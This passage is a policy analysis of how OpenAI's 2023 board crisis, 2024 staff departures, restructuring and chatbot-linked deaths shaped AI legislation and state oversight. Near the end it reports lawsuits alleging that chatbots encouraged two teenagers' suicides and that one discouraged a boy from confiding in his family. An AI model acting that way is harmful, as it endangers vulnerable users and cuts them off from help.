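Altman's dismissal was as sudden as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, but it was much less clear that it had revealed any danger from AI. The directors gave no details of their reasons, and Shear wrote that they "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery. Rumours also spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

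OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released only this summary, so the findings are hard to check.

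In May 2024, Toner, one of the former directors, said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two years later, several of those involved testified in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could still oversee the commercial arm at a time when they expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Altman told the court that he was honest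 and trustworthy. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide who was right about Altman.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. The directors apparently thought that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and that they would need to rely on it if OpenAI ever built something dangerous. They do not appear to have thought that the company was about to release a dangerous product. This was an indirect reason to worry about safety, and the directors did not explain it in November 2023. Toner's claim about the safety processes would have been the most useful detail for anyone seeking new laws, but she did not make it public until six months after the dismissal.

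### How long the coverage lasted

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media worldwide, counts mentions of particular names on American television channels. Its *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* shows that Altman's removal drew the largest burst of cable news coverage of OpenAI or its chief executive in a year. Business channels mentioned them more than general news channels did, although Fox Business and CNN were almost level.

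GDELT counted mentions of names rather than safety terms. Business channels had the most mentions, which suggests that many viewers heard mostly about who would run a very valuable company. The burst of coverage is therefore good evidence that OpenAI drew attention, but weak evidence of attention to AI risks.

On April 13, 2024, about 21 weeks after the dismissal, The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported that the company had "largely faded" from television. GDELT published charts without weekly totals, so the half-life formula can give only a rough upper limit. If "largely faded" means that coverage above the normal level had fallen to a tenth of its peak, the half-life was at most 21 × ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or a little over six weeks. If it had fallen to a twentieth, the limit is about five weeks.

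The real figure was probably much lower, perhaps a week or two, because the dispute was over in five days and coverage could have reached its April level long before April. A smooth curve is also a simplification, because Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI at the end of February and the release of WilmerHale's findings in March must each have briefly brought the crisis back into the news. Even so, nothing in the April post suggests that the crisis left OpenAI with permanently more television coverage.

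### What Washington did

Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios during the crisis that he saw more need than ever for Congress to set "some rules of the road" for AI. The Axios reporters expected other lawmakers to draw the same conclusion. But a Democratic aide told them the dismissal would not change the work already under way. The aide said congressional staff responded to what AI companies were making, not to changes in their leadership, and that another company would become the "poster child".

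The aide's prediction was closer to what happened. Congress had left Washington for Thanksgiving before the board acted, and by the time members returned, Altman was back at work. Axios's November 27 list of the week's hearings included broadband, critical minerals and social media censorship. One hearing was about AI in health care, but it was part of a series the committee had already begun. No congressional hearing or bill devoted to the dismissal appears to have followed, nor any federal inquiry into whether OpenAI's internal checks were good enough for the systems it was building.

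The dismissal may have led to no legislation partly because Congress had no bill ready to pass. When the WorldCom scandal broke in 2002, a Senate committee had already approved a bill. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, but only in outline. Some people in Washington suspected that licensing would protect large companies from smaller competitors. Members also disagreed about which risks mattered. According to Axios, some congressional offices regarded Altman's warnings about AGI as a distraction from discrimination and lost jobs. The dispute within OpenAI's board gave those offices little reason to change their view.

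President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, 18 days before Altman's dismissal, so the order was not a response to the crisis. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests, and it was the most important binding action on AI safety that the United States took that year. Fortune's *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that the order would probably need support from Congress, which the crisis did not bring about.

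On November 21, while Altman was negotiating his return, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, voted to let its staff compel companies that sell AI services to provide documents and testimony. Only two working days had passed since the dismissal, so the agency had almost certainly prepared the vote beforehand. It had also been investigating ChatGPT on consumer protection grounds since July.

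The California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a serious AI safety bill, in February 2024. He had published an outline of it in September 2023, before Altman's dismissal.

The reforms that dealt most directly with the board's failure came from OpenAI itself. In March 2024 it announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. No government had required these measures or could enforce them.

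### The competition and securities inquiries

Regulators did react to the crisis, but they were interested in Microsoft's power over OpenAI and in whether OpenAI had misled its investors.

| Authority | Start | Legal question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | December 8, 2023 | Had Microsoft gained enough control of OpenAI for the partnership to count as a merger? | No (March 2025) |
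| US Federal Trade Commission | Press reports on December 8, 2023; formal orders in January 2024 | Do large companies' investments in AI developers harm competition? | A staff report in January 2025, with no finding that anyone had broken the law |
| European Commission | January 2024 | Had Microsoft gained lasting control of OpenAI under EU merger rules? | No (June 2024), though the Commission kept asking about exclusivity terms |
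| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Press reports in February 2024 | Had OpenAI misled investors? | No case appears to have followed |

The British inquiry is the clearest example of a government body acting because of the crisis. The CMA said it was asking for comments "in light of" several developments in OpenAI's governance, some involving Microsoft (quoted in Legal IT Insider, *UK’s competition authority examines whether the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI*). Jones (2023), in *The U.K. just put Microsoft under the spotlight for its partnership*, connected the inquiry to the nonvoting board seat that Microsoft had just obtained. The partnership dated from 2019, so the new factor was the evidence of how much influence Microsoft had.

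Germany's competition authority decided in September 2023 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not subject to German merger control. It published the decision on November 15, two days before the dismissal. In a joint submission to the CMA, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) and other organisations pointed out that the German authority would have to re-examine the partnership if Microsoft's influence grew. They argued that the events at OpenAI appeared to meet this condition.

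British merger law recognises several degrees of control, including "material influence", the ability to affect another company's policy, and "de facto control", the ability to determine it in practice. Moving from the first to the second can count as a new merger even if no shares change hands. After 15 months, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had material influence but had not moved on to de facto control. Microsoft had given up its board seat in July 2024, which weakened the case for intervening. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that some critics blamed politics, arguing that the British government had been pressing regulators to put economic growth first. The CMA's published reasoning concerns control, and the critics' argument is hard to test.

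The crisis had less influence on the American and European reviews of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The FTC sent orders to Amazon, Google and Anthropic as well as to Microsoft and OpenAI, which suggests it was interested in such partnerships more broadly.

The securities inquiry was more closely linked to the board's accusation. According to press reports, the SEC was examining Altman's internal communications to find out whether the company had misled investors, and federal prosecutors in New York had been asking about his statements since November. If a board says that its chief executive has not been candid, investors may reasonably wonder whether he was candid with them. WilmerHale later found that the board had not acted out of concern about statements to investors.

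These inquiries could arguably count as AI safety policy. If a large investor can reverse a board's decision, the board cannot stop the company from doing something dangerous, so limiting the investor's power would also protect safety. Steve Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told Axios during the crisis that Microsoft's ambitions threatened both innovation and safety. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had drawn the opposite lesson from the board's. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance because "surprises are bad".

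The argument fails because of the limits on what the regulators could do. None of the four legal questions was about whether OpenAI's models might hurt anyone. If the CMA had found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would next have asked whether this harmed competition, and a remedy might have produced more competitors racing to build the same technology. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, told Wired that he considered the race among the largest technology companies dangerous in itself. An investor protection case could have led to penalties for false statements without making any model safer.

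The regulators used the powers they had, much as Congress passed the measures it could after the Columbine shooting. Competition and securities agencies already had the staff and legal authority to investigate a dispute over control and honesty, but no agency had comparable authority over the safety of advanced AI. The crisis therefore led regulators to examine subjects that existing law covered, but it produced no binding action.

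### The EU's AI Act

The crisis was most likely to affect a safety law in the European Union, where a bill was nearly finished. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states were trying to settle the final text by the end of 2023. They were stuck on general-purpose models, often called foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The 2021 draft had concentrated on particular uses of AI and barely mentioned chatbots.

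The Parliament had voted in June 2023 for binding duties on the developers of these models. France, Germany and Italy instead wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". France had a promising developer to protect, Mistral, and so did Germany, Aleph Alpha. Reuters revealed the three governments' joint paper on November 18, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

The dismissal came at a bad time for a proposal to trust AI companies to govern themselves. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Wired that the episode showed "we cannot rely on visionary CEOs" and that regulation was necessary. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank, said that only governments could say no to investors. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Associated Press that commercial interests could easily overwhelm even well-intended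 corporate governance. OpenAI's structure was the best-known attempt by an AI company to restrain itself, and it had failed its first serious test. Altman later conceded, on a podcast quoted by California Insider, that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work".

On December 8, the negotiators agreed on binding rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and give information to the companies building on it. Developers of the most powerful models, those posing "systemic risk", would also have to test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The agreement kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show compliance.

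Most of what the negotiators agreed on predated the crisis. In October, they had discussed a tiered system with stricter rules for the most powerful models. The larger member states then turned against it, and on November 10, a week before the dismissal, the Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting over the issue. The crisis didn't change the timetable either, as the negotiators had already scheduled a final round for December 6. They also had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to OpenAI, since Spain's turn chairing the member states' side ended that month and the next European elections were in June.

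The crisis also changed few people's positions. Benifei had already supported binding rules for months, and the crisis gave him a better argument for them. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, continued to argue against regulating the underlying models, comparing them to a programming language that someone might use to write malware. The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, responded to Altman's dismissal by saying that Altman would be welcome in France.

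The crisis may still have helped opponents of self-regulation in the final bargaining. It made self-regulation harder to defend in public just as France, Germany and Italy were defending it, and a small advantage can matter when both sides have to compromise. Better evidence would be an official from one of those countries saying that the crisis had changed the government's position, or a clause in the act on the power of boards or investors. The act's rules for general-purpose models contain no such clause, and the French government did not seem to have changed its position. Three days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was about to regulate technologies it would no longer produce or invent.

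## OpenAI departures, whistleblowers and restructuring, 2024 to spring 2026

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 drew heavy news coverage but led to no safety law. Two slower disputes at the company over the next two and a half years had more effect on policy. Former employees objected to the way OpenAI silenced people who left, and California law later addressed part of their complaint. OpenAI's attempt to free its business from its nonprofit's control also gave two state attorneys general the chance to demand safety conditions.

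### The departures of May 2024

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to remove Altman and then regretted it, left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Jan Leike resigned within hours. The two had led the company's "superalignment" team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote on May 17 that his researchers had struggled to get enough computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company broke up the team that week.

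Vox then reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing stock worth up to millions of dollars. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had dropped the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that spring, had refused to sign. He told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. He also alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that the companies' own safety rules required.

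In June, Kokotajlo and a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, to set up anonymous ways of reporting concerns, and to let staff go public if those failed. They also pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". AI company employees with safety concerns therefore usually had no legal violation to report.

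These complaints were easier for legislators to act on than the board crisis had been. The old board had kept its reasons to itself, whereas journalists could obtain the exit agreements and legislators could read them. The remedy was also fairly obvious and did not require anyone to decide how dangerous AI was.

### Letters and a hearing in Congress

In July 2024, former OpenAI employees asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's nondisclosure agreements. Companies may not discourage staff from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, and this was one of the few existing rules that the agreements might have broken.

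That July, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, led a letter from five senators asking OpenAI whether it would keep its promise of computing power for safety research and whether it would enforce non-disparagement agreements. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws since the 1980s, asked the company for copies of the agreements.

On September 17, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on what insiders knew about AI. Richard Blumenthal chaired it, as he had chaired Frances Haugen's hearing three years earlier. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, and former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems. Toner said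 her time on the board had taught her how fragile internal safeguards are when money is at stake.

Toner testified ten months after the board dismissed Altman, which is a long delay for a focusing event. Her testimony looks more like the result of several events building up, since the senators invited her along with people who had left three different companies. The hearing did not lead directly to a law on the theft of powerful models, the danger Saunders described, and the federal bill that followed eight months later was about whistleblowers.

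### What the departures added to SB 1047

California legislators were already considering Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether their systems could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and to take precautions. Several versions of the bill were published in 2024, so one can check which whistleblower protections predated the departures.

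Some of the bill's whistleblower protections predated the OpenAI departures. The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dates from February 7, three months before Sutskever and Leike left. It said a developer could not stop employees from telling the state attorney general that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules, or punish them for doing so. The amended text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) shows that by April 16 Wiener had added an anonymous reporting channel inside the company, with monthly updates for the person who complained. That version also covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on dangerous capabilities. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and its opponents objected mainly to other parts of it.

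The "right to warn" letter appeared about two weeks before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on June 18. The committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), opens with three paragraphs quoted from the letter. In one, the signatories argued that special corporate structures could not make up for AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. At the time, the bill protected only people who reported violations of its own rules, but Wiener had promised the committee further amendments on whistleblowers.

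The amendments addressed the gap that the letter had identified. The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* also allowed employees to report that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". This protection extended to models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. Developers could not use "terms and conditions of employment" to stop such reports, and employees could make them to the state labor commissioner as well as the attorney general.

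In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped to add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements. The text changed within weeks, and the change addressed the weakness that the insiders had exposed. Together with her explanation, this is better evidence than most claims about the effect of an AI company's internal disputes have.

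However, the effect was confined to the bill's whistleblower section. The rules on testing, shutdown and reporting incidents were already in the February text. The industry had little interest in fighting over the whistleblower section. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers long letters against the bill that hardly mentioned that section. The companies attacked the testing requirements, which they said would hurt startups and developers who release their models free to the public.

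Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed SB 1047 in September, after both houses had passed it (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The veto also blocked the bill's whistleblower protections, which insiders had improved and almost nobody opposed. Broad-Cavanagh (2024) considered their loss crucial in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*.

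### The federal bill, SB 53 and RAISE

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. A worker whose employer retaliated could win back the job and receive double the lost pay.

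The bill has clear links to the events of 2024. Senator Grassley's office said the reason for it was AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. Two cosponsors had also dealt with the complaints about OpenAI, since Schatz had led the July letter and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders and Toner. But Grassley had spent decades extending whistleblower protections to one industry after another, so he might eventually have turned to AI even without Kokotajlo.

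The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to Senator Grassley's office. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no further action.

California moved faster. Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, and its first substantial version kept only SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) called it a slimmed-down version of the vetoed bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, recorded no timely opposition, and the full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

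Wiener then added rules for the companies themselves. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Newsom had convened a group of experts after the veto to propose a policy for the most powerful models. The experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener used their work to require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents. The stronger bill led to more bargaining. Between September 2 and 5, legislators rewrote dozens of lines, restricting who could use the whistleblower protections, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Earlier drafts had covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the final one covered only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of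 the bill's sponsoring groups, said companies had wanted less risk of bad publicity and exposed trade secrets. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025 with protections for employees who disclosed serious risks. The legislature removed those protections before passing the bill in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it without them in December. The removal mattered less because New York's general labour law has since 2022 protected workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a rule.

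| Text | Who could use the protection | What they could report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Employees | Violations of the bill's safety rules |
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Employees, corporate officers, and some contractors and unpaid advisers | The same |
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | The same people, and some subcontractors | Violations, and unreasonable risks of critical harm that break no law |
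| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 (not passed) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities or violations, reported in good faith |
| SB 53, September 2025 (in force) | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Nobody specifically, since general state law applies | The same |

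SB 53 therefore kept the main thing the departures had added to SB 1047. Under the enacted section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a covered employee can report a grave danger even if it breaks no law, and a developer may not adopt any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents such a report. SB 53 dropped the coverage of contractors, which Wiener had drafted before the departures. This is a loss in an industry where contractors often outnumber employees. Ordinary staff are less affected, because California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report that a company is violating SB 53 or another law.

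The danger must also be extreme. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The test in India that Kokotajlo described would almost certainly not qualify. But an employee might be able to report a similar test today as a violation, because large developers must now follow their own published safety frameworks, and skipping a required approval could breach one.

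SB 53 also does not ban agreements like the ones Vox exposed. Tech Policy Press points out that the law prohibits restrictive agreements only where they prevent the disclosures it protects. Those disclosures go to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority inside the company. A developer could still pay a departing researcher to promise never to criticise it in public, the practice that caused the outcry.

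### Why two attorneys general had a say over OpenAI

The other dispute concerned OpenAI's structure. Investors disliked having a nonprofit board control their money, and the company's October 2024 funding round depended partly on a promise to change this. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have no control over how OpenAI built AI.

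OpenAI could not restructure just by agreement with its investors, as a normal company could, because it was legally a charity. Donors do not own a charity, and the public it serves usually cannot sue when its directors betray its purpose, so American states have the attorney general act for the public. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's founders had incorporated it in Delaware to benefit all of humanity, so at least on paper Jennings represented everyone.

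California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had similar authority because OpenAI operated and held its assets in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state statute that gives him the main responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

The attorneys general could act without new legislation. Like the competition and securities agencies that had looked into OpenAI, they had no general authority over AI safety, but they could make a charity keep to its purpose, and OpenAI had written safe development into its purpose in 2015. They also had leverage, because a lawsuit by either state could have delayed OpenAI's restructuring for years and scared off investors.

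Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the planned conversion. Critics also pressed Bonta to act. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that control of OpenAI alone was worth at least $30 billion and told The Markup (2025) that the nonprofit board was exerting no meaningful authority over the business. In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". But ten days earlier, OpenAI had dropped the most disputed part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

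### The conditions of October 2025

The two attorneys general agreed in late October 2025 not to oppose the revised restructuring. In return, OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions.

The nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new company, which has the same mission. When deciding on safety and security, the directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when the risk is within the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors.

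Other conditions help the states check on the company. OpenAI must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a reduction in the nonprofit's own rights. Senior executives must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and he can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review major transactions. The agreement counts as binding action because it ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute about it.

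It is harder to tell how much the conditions helped. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three advocates who had opposed the conversion, compares the result with two earlier structures. The result is far better than OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no say over safety and the attorneys general with almost nothing to supervise. It looks worse than the structure that existed when the board dismissed Altman. The nonprofit has lost its general control of the company and its right to govern any AGI, but it keeps approval rights over safety and the power to choose directors. Much of what the attorneys general won therefore preserved part of the control the nonprofit already had.

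The paper also identifies weak points. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the safety committee's exact powers. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt the nonprofit to favour speed. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* likewise thought the for-profit company could end up in control.

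Still, the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more actively than before, as Not For Private Gain concedes. They always had the power to intervene, but OpenAI was not previously required to meet them regularly. If the safety committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, a state could now argue in court that the committee's members had breached their duties.

### How far the conditions came from a governance dispute

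As of spring 2026, the October agreements were the clearest case of a dispute over control of an AI company leading to binding safety obligations. But the dispute was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because OpenAI planned the conversion, announced it in stages and negotiated over it for a year. The attorneys general review such transactions as part of their job, so they did not need public alarm to put this one on their agenda.

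The November 2023 crisis and the departures of 2024 contributed indirectly. Altman's return prompted Public Citizen to ask Bonta in January 2024 whether OpenAI still deserved to be treated as a charity. In a statement that TipRanks reprinted, Bonta said his office had investigated the restructuring for "the last year and a half". If that figure is exact, the investigation began around April 2024, well before OpenAI announced a plan, but he may have been rounding up.

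The safety committee is a more concrete link. OpenAI created it on May 28, 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left, and made it independent of management that September. The company did not say it was responding to the departures, and it was also starting to train a new model, which is another possible reason for the committee. OpenAI set up the committee voluntarily while under criticism, but 17 months later it could not drop it without breaking an agreement with two states. If the departures did prompt the committee, they contributed indirectly to that binding commitment.

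Harm to users also brought pressure on OpenAI. On September 5, 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to its board about reports linking chatbots to several deaths. "The recent deaths are unacceptable", they wrote, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that they also reminded the board that its restructuring plan was subject to review. Bonta later said that OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

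The order of events helps separate the two influences. OpenAI conceded in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, four months before that letter. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the concession to pressure from Jennings and Bonta. Elon Musk may also have contributed unintentionally. He tried to buy control of OpenAI in February 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence. The promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers, one of the vaguest conditions in California's agreement, probably resulted more from the deaths.

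The attorneys general could impose conditions on OpenAI because its founders had chosen an unusual legal form and its managers later wanted to change it. Charity law would not give them the same power over OpenAI's main competitors. Google and Meta are ordinary companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in Delaware normally only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose.

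### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to stop the conversion in court. He sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in August. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaking a shared promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Twelve former employees filed a brief supporting him in April 2025. OpenAI responded that he wanted to weaken a competitor to his own AI company.

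The possible remedies went far beyond what the attorneys general obtained. Ruwitch (2026) reports that the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on May 18, 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they decided only that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because there was so much evidence for it. Musk promised to appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

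The lawsuit put insiders' accounts of November 2023 on the public record under oath, in more detail than any legislature had, but it did not change what OpenAI is required to do. As a private plaintiff, Musk had to show that he personally had a claim and had brought it in time, and his rivalry with the company made his motives an issue. The attorneys general acted for the public before the conversion was complete, and they could settle for partial concessions.

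### Expertise or employment rules

Supporters of whistleblower laws argue that insiders matter mainly because they know things that officials cannot learn otherwise. Senator Coons's office (2025) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, on employees' "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety". Saunders's testimony about stealing models is a good example, since no outsider could have known what he described. Insiders also stay useful long after the news about them fades, as Toner did. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, was still campaigning over the restructuring in 2025. His group thanked former employees, among others, for improving the outcome, though campaigners are not neutral judges of their own influence.

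The laws support a more modest view of the departures' influence. The only AI statute provision closely traceable to the 2024 departures is an employment rule, and its final version protects a small group of staff. Saunders's warning led to no federal law on protecting models from theft. SB 53's duties to publish safety plans and report incidents come more from SB 1047's original drafters and Newsom's experts than from anyone who resigned.

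Employment rules were probably the easiest thing for legislators to agree on, because people can accept that engineers should be allowed to speak to the attorney general whether they think AI could kill everyone or find that idea absurd. The rules may have a larger effect later if a protected employee reports something that leads a state to act, but employees would have to trust a law whose final version excludes most of their colleagues.

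## Laws that followed chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes

The disputes at OpenAI were about dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. In the same years, chatbots and image generators harmed people, many of them teenagers, and some victims and parents spoke publicly about it. California, Congress and the European Union each passed binding laws afterwards, though some of these laws are less closely connected to the events than their dates suggest.

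### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She claimed that the company had made the product addictive and that the bot had encouraged her son to "come home" just before he died. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

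Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

The public learned of each death months after it happened. Such delays are common. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in a database compiled largely from news reports. They also caution that counts of reported incidents do not measure how often a technology does harm, because they rise with use and media interest. For the chatbot deaths, it makes sense to start from the date of the lawsuit, when legislators and the public could first react.

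Federal officials appeared to react quickly to the Raine lawsuit. Sixteen days after it was filed, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Five days later, Adam's father and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee.

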